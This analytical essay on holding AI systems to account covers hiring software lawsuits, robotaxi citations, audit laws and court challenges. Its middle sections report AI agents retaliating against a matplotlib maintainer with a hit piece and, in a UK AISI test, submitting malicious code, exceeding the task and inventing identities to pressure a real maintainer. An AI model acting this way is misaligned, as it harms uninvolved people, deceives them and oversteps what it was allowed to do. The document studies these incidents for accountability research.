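Air Canada both ran the website and dealt with the customer. But an employer that rejects a job applicant often rents its software from another company, which can say that it only supplies a tool.

Derek Mobley, a black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through a screening platform run by the company Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. US laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on the employer's behalf, so Mobley has to show that the company was acting for the employers.

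In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. She reasoned that because Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, it did not simply apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". By contrast, she said, a company that makes a spreadsheet is not the employer's agent if the employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty.

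A legal agent normally acts under the control of whoever it represents, but employers can't inspect Workday's rules or supervise them in operation. Chang argues that the right of control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can override a result, turn off a feature or end the contract. But almost any customer can end a contract, so that power doesn't distinguish an agent from an ordinary supplier. Chang's other test, how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision, is better. Under it, the vendor is an agent if recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do. European judges use a similar test when they ask whether a bank "draws strongly" on a credit score.

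Under the same test, some developers would not be liable. An employer that downloads a free model and runs it alone has delegated nothing to the model's developer. Chang also discusses a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information, but he had chosen the question, realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was wrong, and remained free to decide what to do with it.

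Mobley's case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, according to SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. A ruling in March 2026 drew a lot of commentary, but Bussing read the order and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed little.

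In the latest ruling, in mid-2026, Lin largely refused to dismiss the newest version of the claims, as Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*. The dispute was mostly procedural, according to Duane Morris. Workday said the plaintiffs had not tied their claims closely enough to California and had added allegations without permission. After more than three years, no court has decided whether the software discriminated. The ruling on agency established only that Workday could be liable if Mobley's allegations are true.

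California's regulations have included a similar rule since October 2025. They define an agent as anyone who performs a function traditionally performed by the employer, including through an automated system. If Workday loses, it may pass some of the cost back to employers through its contracts. Applicants would still gain something, because they could sue one company that knows how the software works instead of a hundred employers that don't.

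### The car that police could not ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The department posted about the stop on Facebook, where many people were angry that Waymo had not received a ticket. A police sergeant told the Associated Press that officers could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation.

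Officers could always give driverless cars parking tickets, because they can leave a ticket on the car. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). California could therefore already fine a company over a car with nobody in it. Its rules on moving violations didn't provide for this because they were old and assumed a licensed driver, not because the cars use machine learning.

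The parking fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. They don't seem to have discouraged Waymo much, since it received almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its fleet may have grown, but paying $115 may also be cheaper than looking for a legal space.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when an autonomous vehicle commits a moving violation. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative. The company must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

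The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate, but does not itself impose a fine. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. The DMV reviews each notice and decides whether the company needs to fix anything. If the company can't make the fix, or if the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

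The Teamsters union called this unequal enforcement, because a human driver would get a ticket for the same turn. Arizona and Texas do let police ticket robotaxis, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. The union is right about the inequality, but an ordinary traffic fine would hardly affect a company of Waymo's size, and its permit is worth far more. More strangely, the DMV relies on the company to deliver the complaint against itself. Self-reporting went badly in Cruise's case, although here the police could compare the notices they issued with those the DMV received.

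The DMV has used its power over permits. On 17 November 2026 it banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

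In June Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them drive into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The recall apparently didn't solve the problem. The ban immediately removed the danger from California's freeways, and the DMV didn't have to identify the engineer who had made the mistake.

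California can also impose fines when it chooses to. In October it announced fines for robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

### New York City's hiring law

Regulators can't tell that a hiring program is biased just by observing a company from the outside. New York City tried to solve this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain hiring software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day.

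The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths guideline. But the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number, though it may then be sued under other laws.

Early in the law's life, 155 students searched for these documents as if they were looking for work. Among 391 employers they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, as Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance*. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means one of three things:

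- the employer relies on the software's output alone
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose an employer combines a software score with marks for a test and an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each. If the employer changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 34 for the test and 33 for the interview, it can say that the law no longer applies, although the software may still cause the same applicants to be rejected.

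The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit can't know whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is about $550,000 a year and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

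This may explain why the published audits look so good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96 percent of the impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Many of the audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and including those applicants could have pushed the ratios below 0.8. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

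In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law over its first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

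The department mostly waits for complaints. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its page on the law, invites people to report employers that used software without an audit. Applicants can rarely do this, because they don't know an employer used software if it also failed to send the required notice.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. But it declined to study why so few people complain, look for violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the problems the auditors had found. These were arguably the most important recommendations, since handling complaints better won't help much if hardly anyone can make one.

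Better enforcement also wouldn't change the definition. The city could instead cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the result, and require employers to file their audits with the department. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Employers there can't comply just by publishing a bad audit result.

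### Clearview's European fines

A regulator can prove a violation and impose a large fine but still collect nothing. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face recognition service for police. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has not paid any of these fines, which total almost €96 million.

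Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The GDPR does cover foreign companies that monitor people in Europe, but a European regulator can't seize money in New York without help from American courts. Uber, by contrast, has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so it has to take a Dutch fine seriously.

Regulators and campaigners have also begun to pursue the people who run Clearview. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, which could affect the managers if they travel to Europe.

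American residents got further, because Clearview can't ignore American courts. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave people in the database a 23 percent stake in Clearview, because it did not have enough cash to pay them. The stake was then worth about $52 million, so the victims now gain if the company that took their photographs prospers.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

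Courts have had much less trouble sanctioning lawyers who rely on AI. In 2023 two New York lawyers whose client was suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. Avianca's lawyers told the judge they could not find the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

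Three things make it easy to punish a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, so it is clear who is responsible. Fake citations are also easy to catch, because the judge is already reading the brief and the opposing lawyer has every reason to spend a few minutes checking them. Finally, the judge can impose a penalty in the same case, without waiting for a regulator or a new lawsuit, and without finding out why ChatGPT invented the cases.

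The lawyer is not a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked up the cases. But Cigna's doctors had no time to read the files behind the denials they signed.

Sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from filing material invented by AI. The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected hundreds of court cases involving such material. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment were enough. The number of cases is rising, but more lawyers now use AI and more judges look for its mistakes, so the penalties may still deter some lawyers. Even when penalties don't deter, courts identify the person responsible, hear her explanation and impose a consequence, usually within months.

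### Is losing customers punishment enough?

Some people think that most of this is unnecessary, because a company whose AI treats people badly will lose their business. Customers can leave immediately, without a lawyer or a regulator, and a large enough loss can hurt a company more than any fine. This works best when the person harmed is also the one who pays:

| Company | Who bears the harm | Who pays the company |
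|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Passengers | Passengers |
| Workday | Job applicants | Employers |
| Waymo | Passengers and other road users | Passengers |
| Clearview | Anyone with a photograph online | Mostly police |

Moffatt could fly with another airline next time, but Mobley can't take his business away from Workday because he was never its customer. He could refuse to apply to employers that use its software, but he would lose the chance of a job and Workday would lose nothing. An employer may never learn that the software rejected a good candidate, so it has little reason to stop using it. Similarly, people can't remove themselves from Clearview's database by declining to buy its product.

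According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 relies partly on job seekers to push employers towards fairer tools. The law's audits and notices are supposed to let applicants avoid employers with biased software. But an applicant would have found notices from only 13 of the 391 employers studied.

Customers who leave also don't get an explanation. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit" (leaving) from "voice" (complaining in order to change something). He noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the company loses the people most likely to complain. If Moffatt had switched airlines, Air Canada would have lost a few fares but would never have had to defend its chatbot before a tribunal.

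## Who answers for an AI agent whose owner is unknown?

Moffatt knew that Air Canada ran the chatbot, and the police in San Bruno knew that the car was Waymo's. Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know who is behind it, because the account it uses may not show who set it up. An agent carries out long tasks using accounts and tools that someone has given it, and it can write code, send messages and publish web pages for days without supervision.

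The people behind an agent may also be strangers to each other. One company trains the language model that chooses each step. Someone else writes the software that turns the model's output into actions, and volunteers may add plug-ins. The operator, whoever runs the agent, gives it a goal and starts it. With a company's chatbot, the customer can pursue the company and leave it to sort out responsibility with its suppliers. But when a hobbyist downloads and runs free agent software, the software's author may not know the hobbyist exists.

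### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which code changes to accept, and AI tools had begun to flood them with poor ones. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to be backed by a human who understood the change, as Shambaugh explained in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

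In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub, the site where its developers work. The code was clearly AI-generated, according to the programmer Willison (2026), and the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji popular among users of OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

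Shambaugh investigated and published his findings on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. GitHub's public records showed that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

Shambaugh couldn't tell from the timing whether the operator had told the agent to retaliate against anyone who got in its way. To find out, he needed the history of SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character and goals. Both the operator and the agent can edit it. According to The Decoder, OpenClaw's standard template describes the file to the agent as "yours to evolve".

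Asking the agent didn't help. In one comment, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and sensibly gave it little weight, because a model's account of itself is no substitute for a record. An operator can switch an agent off, although the agent wrote in the same comment that an operator can do little to correct one except add a note to its instructions.

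Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary. To rule out impostors, he suggested that the operator send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the agent without revealing a name.

More than a week after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

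The agent's operator gave Shambaugh an explanation, but chose what to include and faced no known penalty. Shambaugh got a much better response from the news site Ars Technica, whose senior AI reporter had used AI while covering the story and published invented quotes attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, the site admitted the error, and more than 1,300 people commented on its statement. AI had produced false or damaging text about Shambaugh in both cases, but only Ars Technica was publicly identified and had a reputation at risk.

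### Are some agents impossible to hold to account?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the Rathbun case in *No One to Blame* to argue that accountability for AI sometimes fails for a deeper reason than poor standards or missing audits. They argue that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, nobody can fill the role Bovens calls the actor. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability" because the arrangement itself makes accountability impossible.

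The framework draws on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and other AI professionals. It groups 20 conditions that obstruct accountability into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as opacity and the problem of many hands. Others are newer, such as agents that start further agents, which lengthens the chain of responsibility faster than anyone can trace it. Two conditions came up only in the interviews. One is that AI can't be sanctioned, which interviewees asserted without giving a legal or philosophical reason. The other is that people who build or run AI systems often don't know that accountability standards for their work exist, which limits how much a new standard would help.

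Nguyen and colleagues then turned each condition into a question and applied all 20 questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account. They detected 17 of the conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring too readily to the software, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and the pursuit of profit. They also noted that the agent was the only party anyone could see, a reversal of the usual worry that a company will hide behind a chatbot that seems human.

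The count of 17 is less informative than it looks. Three of the questions ask whether the AI has legal personhood, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or learn from consequences. The answers would also be no for Air Canada's chatbot, but Moffatt still won. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found so many conditions because OpenClaw is unusually autonomous. They also count OpenClaw's licence, which disclaims liability, as an obstacle. But a licence generally binds only those who accept it, so it wouldn't stop Shambaugh from suing the operator.

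Their main claim is that "no effort within a persisting configuration can achieve accountability". They also concede that the configuration can usually change, for example through new liability rules, which weakens the claim considerably. Shambaugh's public appeal persuaded the operator to give a partial account. If the appeal counts as changing the configuration, then so would any effort that works, and the claim is true by definition. If it doesn't, the claim is too strong, because an effort within the configuration achieved some accountability.

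Nguyen and colleagues call accountability impossible only when nobody who might answer has the necessary capacities. Their example is an AI system, which can't experience punishment or remorse. That is a good reason not to try to sanction the agent Rathbun, but it also had a human operator who could have answered questions and paid damages. Shambaugh's problem was finding that person. Accountability would be closer to impossible if an agent kept running after its operator had died. A hosting company could still shut it down, but nobody could explain what its instructions had been for.

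### An agent run by the UK government

In July 2026 an agent again pressured a software maintainer, but this time investigators knew who was running it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had given several models a cybersecurity challenge. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. An agent running Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

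AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, although the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge. Its *Incident Report*, published a week after the discovery, disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties.

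AISI also described its own part in the incident. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its task. AISI admitted it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

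Investigators could reconstruct far more than Shambaugh could, because AISI had complete transcripts, including written reasoning in which Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. During a long task, software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

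When asked separately, with about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But with 16 added facts, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

A simple misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, though a human who used such tools would have the same file. The researchers caution that they can't verify the model's written reasoning. The replays are stronger evidence because they show what the model did when the facts changed. Running them required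 the original transcripts.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The analysis also called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The analysis was more candid about the model than Anthropic's first statement in August, which had called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

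So far, only the operator and the developer have judged what happened, and both had an interest in how the blame was divided. They also discussed their findings with each other before publishing. AISI is therefore giving the transcripts to METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

The consequences were mostly changes in AISI's own practice. It now requires staff to justify internet access for a test and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's August report mentions no penalty for itself or for Anthropic. By Kun's standard, which requires a sanction, this wasn't accountability. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they were possible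 here, since AISI is part of a government department that answers to Parliament. The public got a much fuller explanation than Shambaugh did, though largely because AISI chose to publish one.

### Number plates for agents

Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, allow them to be traced to their owners, and hold operators liable, and he wanted online platforms to be required to enforce those rules. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, had already examined identifiers and activity logs.

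An identifier is a label on an agent's account or messages that could mark the author as software and carry a code for the operator. Shambaugh had already recognised Rathbun as an agent, so he didn't need the software label, but it might have helped his readers. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, and Nguyen and colleagues note that these appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's post. Shambaugh himself needed the operator's code, backed by someone who had checked the operator's identity.

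A register of operators could make an AI agent's owner traceable, as number plates do for cars. Anyone can read a plate, but the authority that keeps the register gives out the owner's name only for a good reason. In the United States, a victim can already sue an unknown person and ask the court to order a website to hand over the account details, but this takes time and money, and the details may be false. Registration would make identifying the owner cheaper and more reliable.

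An operator who doesn't want to be found could remove the label, since anyone can edit free software. Even an honest operator's agent might evade the system. Mythos 5 invented identities although AISI never told it to, and it probably wouldn't have labelled them. A platform would have to identify agents' accounts itself, and the surest way would be to make everyone else prove they are human.

This is a serious objection, because many people write open-source software under pseudonyms, and some would be in danger if an employer or a government learned their names. The rule could take away their anonymity even though it isn't aimed at them. A platform could ask for registration only when an account behaves like a machine, as Rathbun's did when it worked for 59 hours without a break. That would spare most people, but an operator could get around it by making the agent pause at night.

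Matplotlib's own rule is less intrusive. It requires a person who can explain the code, and a maintainer can question that person without knowing their legal name. The rule works because maintainers decide whether to accept the agent's code. It didn't protect Shambaugh from the blog post, which didn't need anyone's approval.

### Who keeps the log?

Shambaugh could not find out whether the operator had ordered the agent to retaliate or had not planned the attack. If operators had to keep logs of an agent's instructions, every version of its SOUL.md and its actions, a court could tell which had happened.

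But the operator could delete these records. The companies whose models the agent used might each have copies of only part of its work, and a model running on the operator's own computer would leave no outside copy. Courts could presume that a missing log would have hurt the operator's case, which would give operators a reason to keep their logs.

The log of a personal agent might also contain its owner's emails, medical appointments and passwords. The government shouldn't collect these logs in advance, and it doesn't need to, because a court can order the operator to produce the relevant part after a complaint. AISI and Anthropic handled a similar problem with their transcripts by letting a few researchers read the full versions and giving a larger group redacted copies.

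### Who should pay?

Shambaugh thought that either the operator had instructed the agent to retaliate against people, or the agent had started with harmless instructions and come to retaliate by rewriting its own goals. He thought the difference mattered less than many people assumed, since both were bad. The difference would matter a great deal in court if he had to prove fault, because an operator who gave harmless instructions could argue that nobody would have foreseen the attack. Strict liability would make the operator pay in either case. It would also encourage people to think about what an agent might do before letting it use a public account unsupervised.

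Even under an ordinary fault rule, the operator would find it hard to excuse the six days after the attack. By then the story was in the press, and anyone who checked on the agent would have learned what it had done.

The main objection to strict liability is that it would deter careful hobbyists, who couldn't afford a large award and might not find insurance. The law could limit strict liability to agents that publish or contact strangers without a person's approval. A hobbyist could then avoid the risk by reading each message before the agent sends it. This review would make the agent less useful, but the inconvenience would fall on the person who benefits from the agent rather than on strangers like Shambaugh.

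Open-source developers have a stronger case against being held liable. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, who give the software away and can't tell who runs it or for what. If the law made them register every user, some would stop contributing, and anyone could publish a copy without the registration step. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the licence grants irrevocable rights to use the software and that nobody has a central off switch. But the contributors do control the default settings. The default template invites agents to rewrite their own character files, and removing that invitation would take little work and affect every operator who never changes the template.

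Companies that train models also influence how an agent behaves. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, while Opus 5, another Anthropic model, did so in 1 percent on the same tasks. Operators who gave identical instructions could therefore face very different risks depending on the model they picked. The gap may overstate the improvement, because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the challenge was a test of their behaviour.

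An operator who has to compensate a victim could therefore reasonably ask the developer of an unusually reckless model to share the cost. Rathbun's operator would first need a log showing which company's model wrote the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent switched between several.

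## How often do challenges succeed, and what decides them?

Moffatt got his money back from Air Canada, while Shambaugh never learned who had set up the agent that attacked him. Nobody knows which outcome is more common, because most disputes never become public. People give up, settle privately, or never find out that software was involved. Two collections of cases published in 2026 give a partial answer, though both consist mainly of disputes that did become public.

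### The 168 legal cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 about software used in hiring, housing, healthcare, policing, welfare, credit and online platforms. About four fifths are American. Stewart, an independent researcher, reviewed about 800 results from two legal databases, then added enforcement actions by US agencies and cases found by academics, journalists and campaigners. Each case had to include a formal challenge, a harmful decision in which software played a material part, and a record detailed enough to classify.

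Stewart then classified how much evidence the challengers obtained. They had full access if they got the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue that a different input would have changed the result. They had partial access if they got only outputs or could infer patterns from overall figures. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator.

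| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with any access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. That one win was in California, where the state unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

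Detailed explanations made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among challengers who had evidence, the success rate was 94 percent both for those given a detailed explanation and for those given none. In four cases, challengers got a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four challenges failed. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the result fits the example of the lender whose true explanation did not reveal a mistake in the applicant's record.

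### Two gates

Stewart describes a challenge as passing through two gates. The challenger first has to get evidence. A court then decides whether the law recognises the claim, however good the evidence is.

In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had found from the company's results that its software filtered out applicants over 55. That evidence was enough because age discrimination is illegal. Loomis, by contrast, could not get the evidence he needed, because he could not find out how COMPAS had weighed his answers.

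All six challenges that failed with full access were lawsuits against online platforms, including Google, Facebook and the dating app Grindr. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In two of the cases, the plaintiffs argued that recommendation algorithms had amplified harmful content. According to Stewart, they lost even though they showed in detail how this worked.

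These cases do not fit the two gates neatly. American judges usually decide early whether Section 230 applies, assuming that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The six suits failed at this stage, before the companies had to hand over internal documents, so it is odd to classify them as having full access. The Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under anti-terrorism law, and in *Gonzalez v. Google* it avoided the Section 230 question. But Stewart is right that better evidence would not have saved these claims. The Houston teachers failed at the same gate when they argued that the scores measured teaching badly.

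### Does evidence win cases?

Stewart says the figures don't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong tend to drop their cases. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. US government agencies had evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, but they also choose which cases to bring.

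The unresolved cases distort the comparison too. Of the 28 cases without evidence, 17 are still open. If one of those challengers obtains the documents next year, her case will move to another row, but a challenger who loses without them will stay in the bottom row. Failures would therefore accumulate there even if evidence made no difference.

The classification also has problems. Stewart did all of it alone and reclassified 50 cases two weeks later, reaching the same answer on access 94 percent of the time. This shows that the method was consistent, but the classifications could still be wrong. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers made specific, testable claims and no access if their claims were general, so vague challenges were more likely to be counted as having no access to evidence. Sometimes challengers also gained access by winning. CK's case against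 Dun & Bradstreet counts as a success with full access, although she spent years in court because the company would not explain its assessment.

Stewart probably misclassifies the Dutch case about SyRI, the welfare fraud system, by listing it as a success with full access. The government refused to reveal how SyRI worked. Reclassifying the case would raise the number of challenges that succeeded without evidence from one to two.

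The case list at the end of the paper doesn't quite match the table either, though the pattern is much the same. It gives 94 successes in 101 resolved cases with access to evidence and 1 in 14 without. But it includes Amazon's internal review of its own hiring tool, which wasn't a legal challenge, and it counts the audit of New York City's hiring law twice. Evidence might not have helped in five of the 13 listed failures without it. Three involved Uber or Lyft drivers whose contracts required private arbitration, and two were complaints on which a federal agency took no action.

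So the safer conclusion is that very few challengers in the collection won without evidence, not that a person who obtains it has a 93 percent chance of winning. Some who won without it, like the claimants against SyRI, based their argument on the secrecy itself. The Houston teachers, who aren't in Stewart's list, did the same.

### How organisations resist

Pi and colleagues looked beyond lawsuits to protests, strikes, petitions and complaints. They started with 87 candidate cases from the AI Incident Database, earlier research and the news, and studied 43 in detail. The challengers were individuals, campaign groups, unions and other groups of workers, and sometimes regulators, which can have surprisingly little power over a foreign company such as Clearview.

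The organisations they challenged resisted in six main ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, not a product |
| Deny or play down the harm | A vice-president of a US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can complain, or where | São Paulo claimed that facial recognition in its metro was exempt from Brazil's data protection law |
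| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the UK's exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede little, or slowly | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and continued the monitoring |

Such responses aren't always dishonest. After a false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the software. This protected the software's reputation, but it was also fair, because the police had arrested her without independent evidence.

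The paper classifies the results of each case without adding them up. Counting them gives the following totals, with some cases in more than one row:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The organisation abandoned the system | 16 |
| A policy, law or service changed | 15 |
| The organisation repaired the system | 5 |
| The people affected received compensation | 6 |
| They got back what they had lost, such as a benefit or a grade | 5 |
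| Symbolic change or none | 6 |
| At least partly unresolved | 16 |

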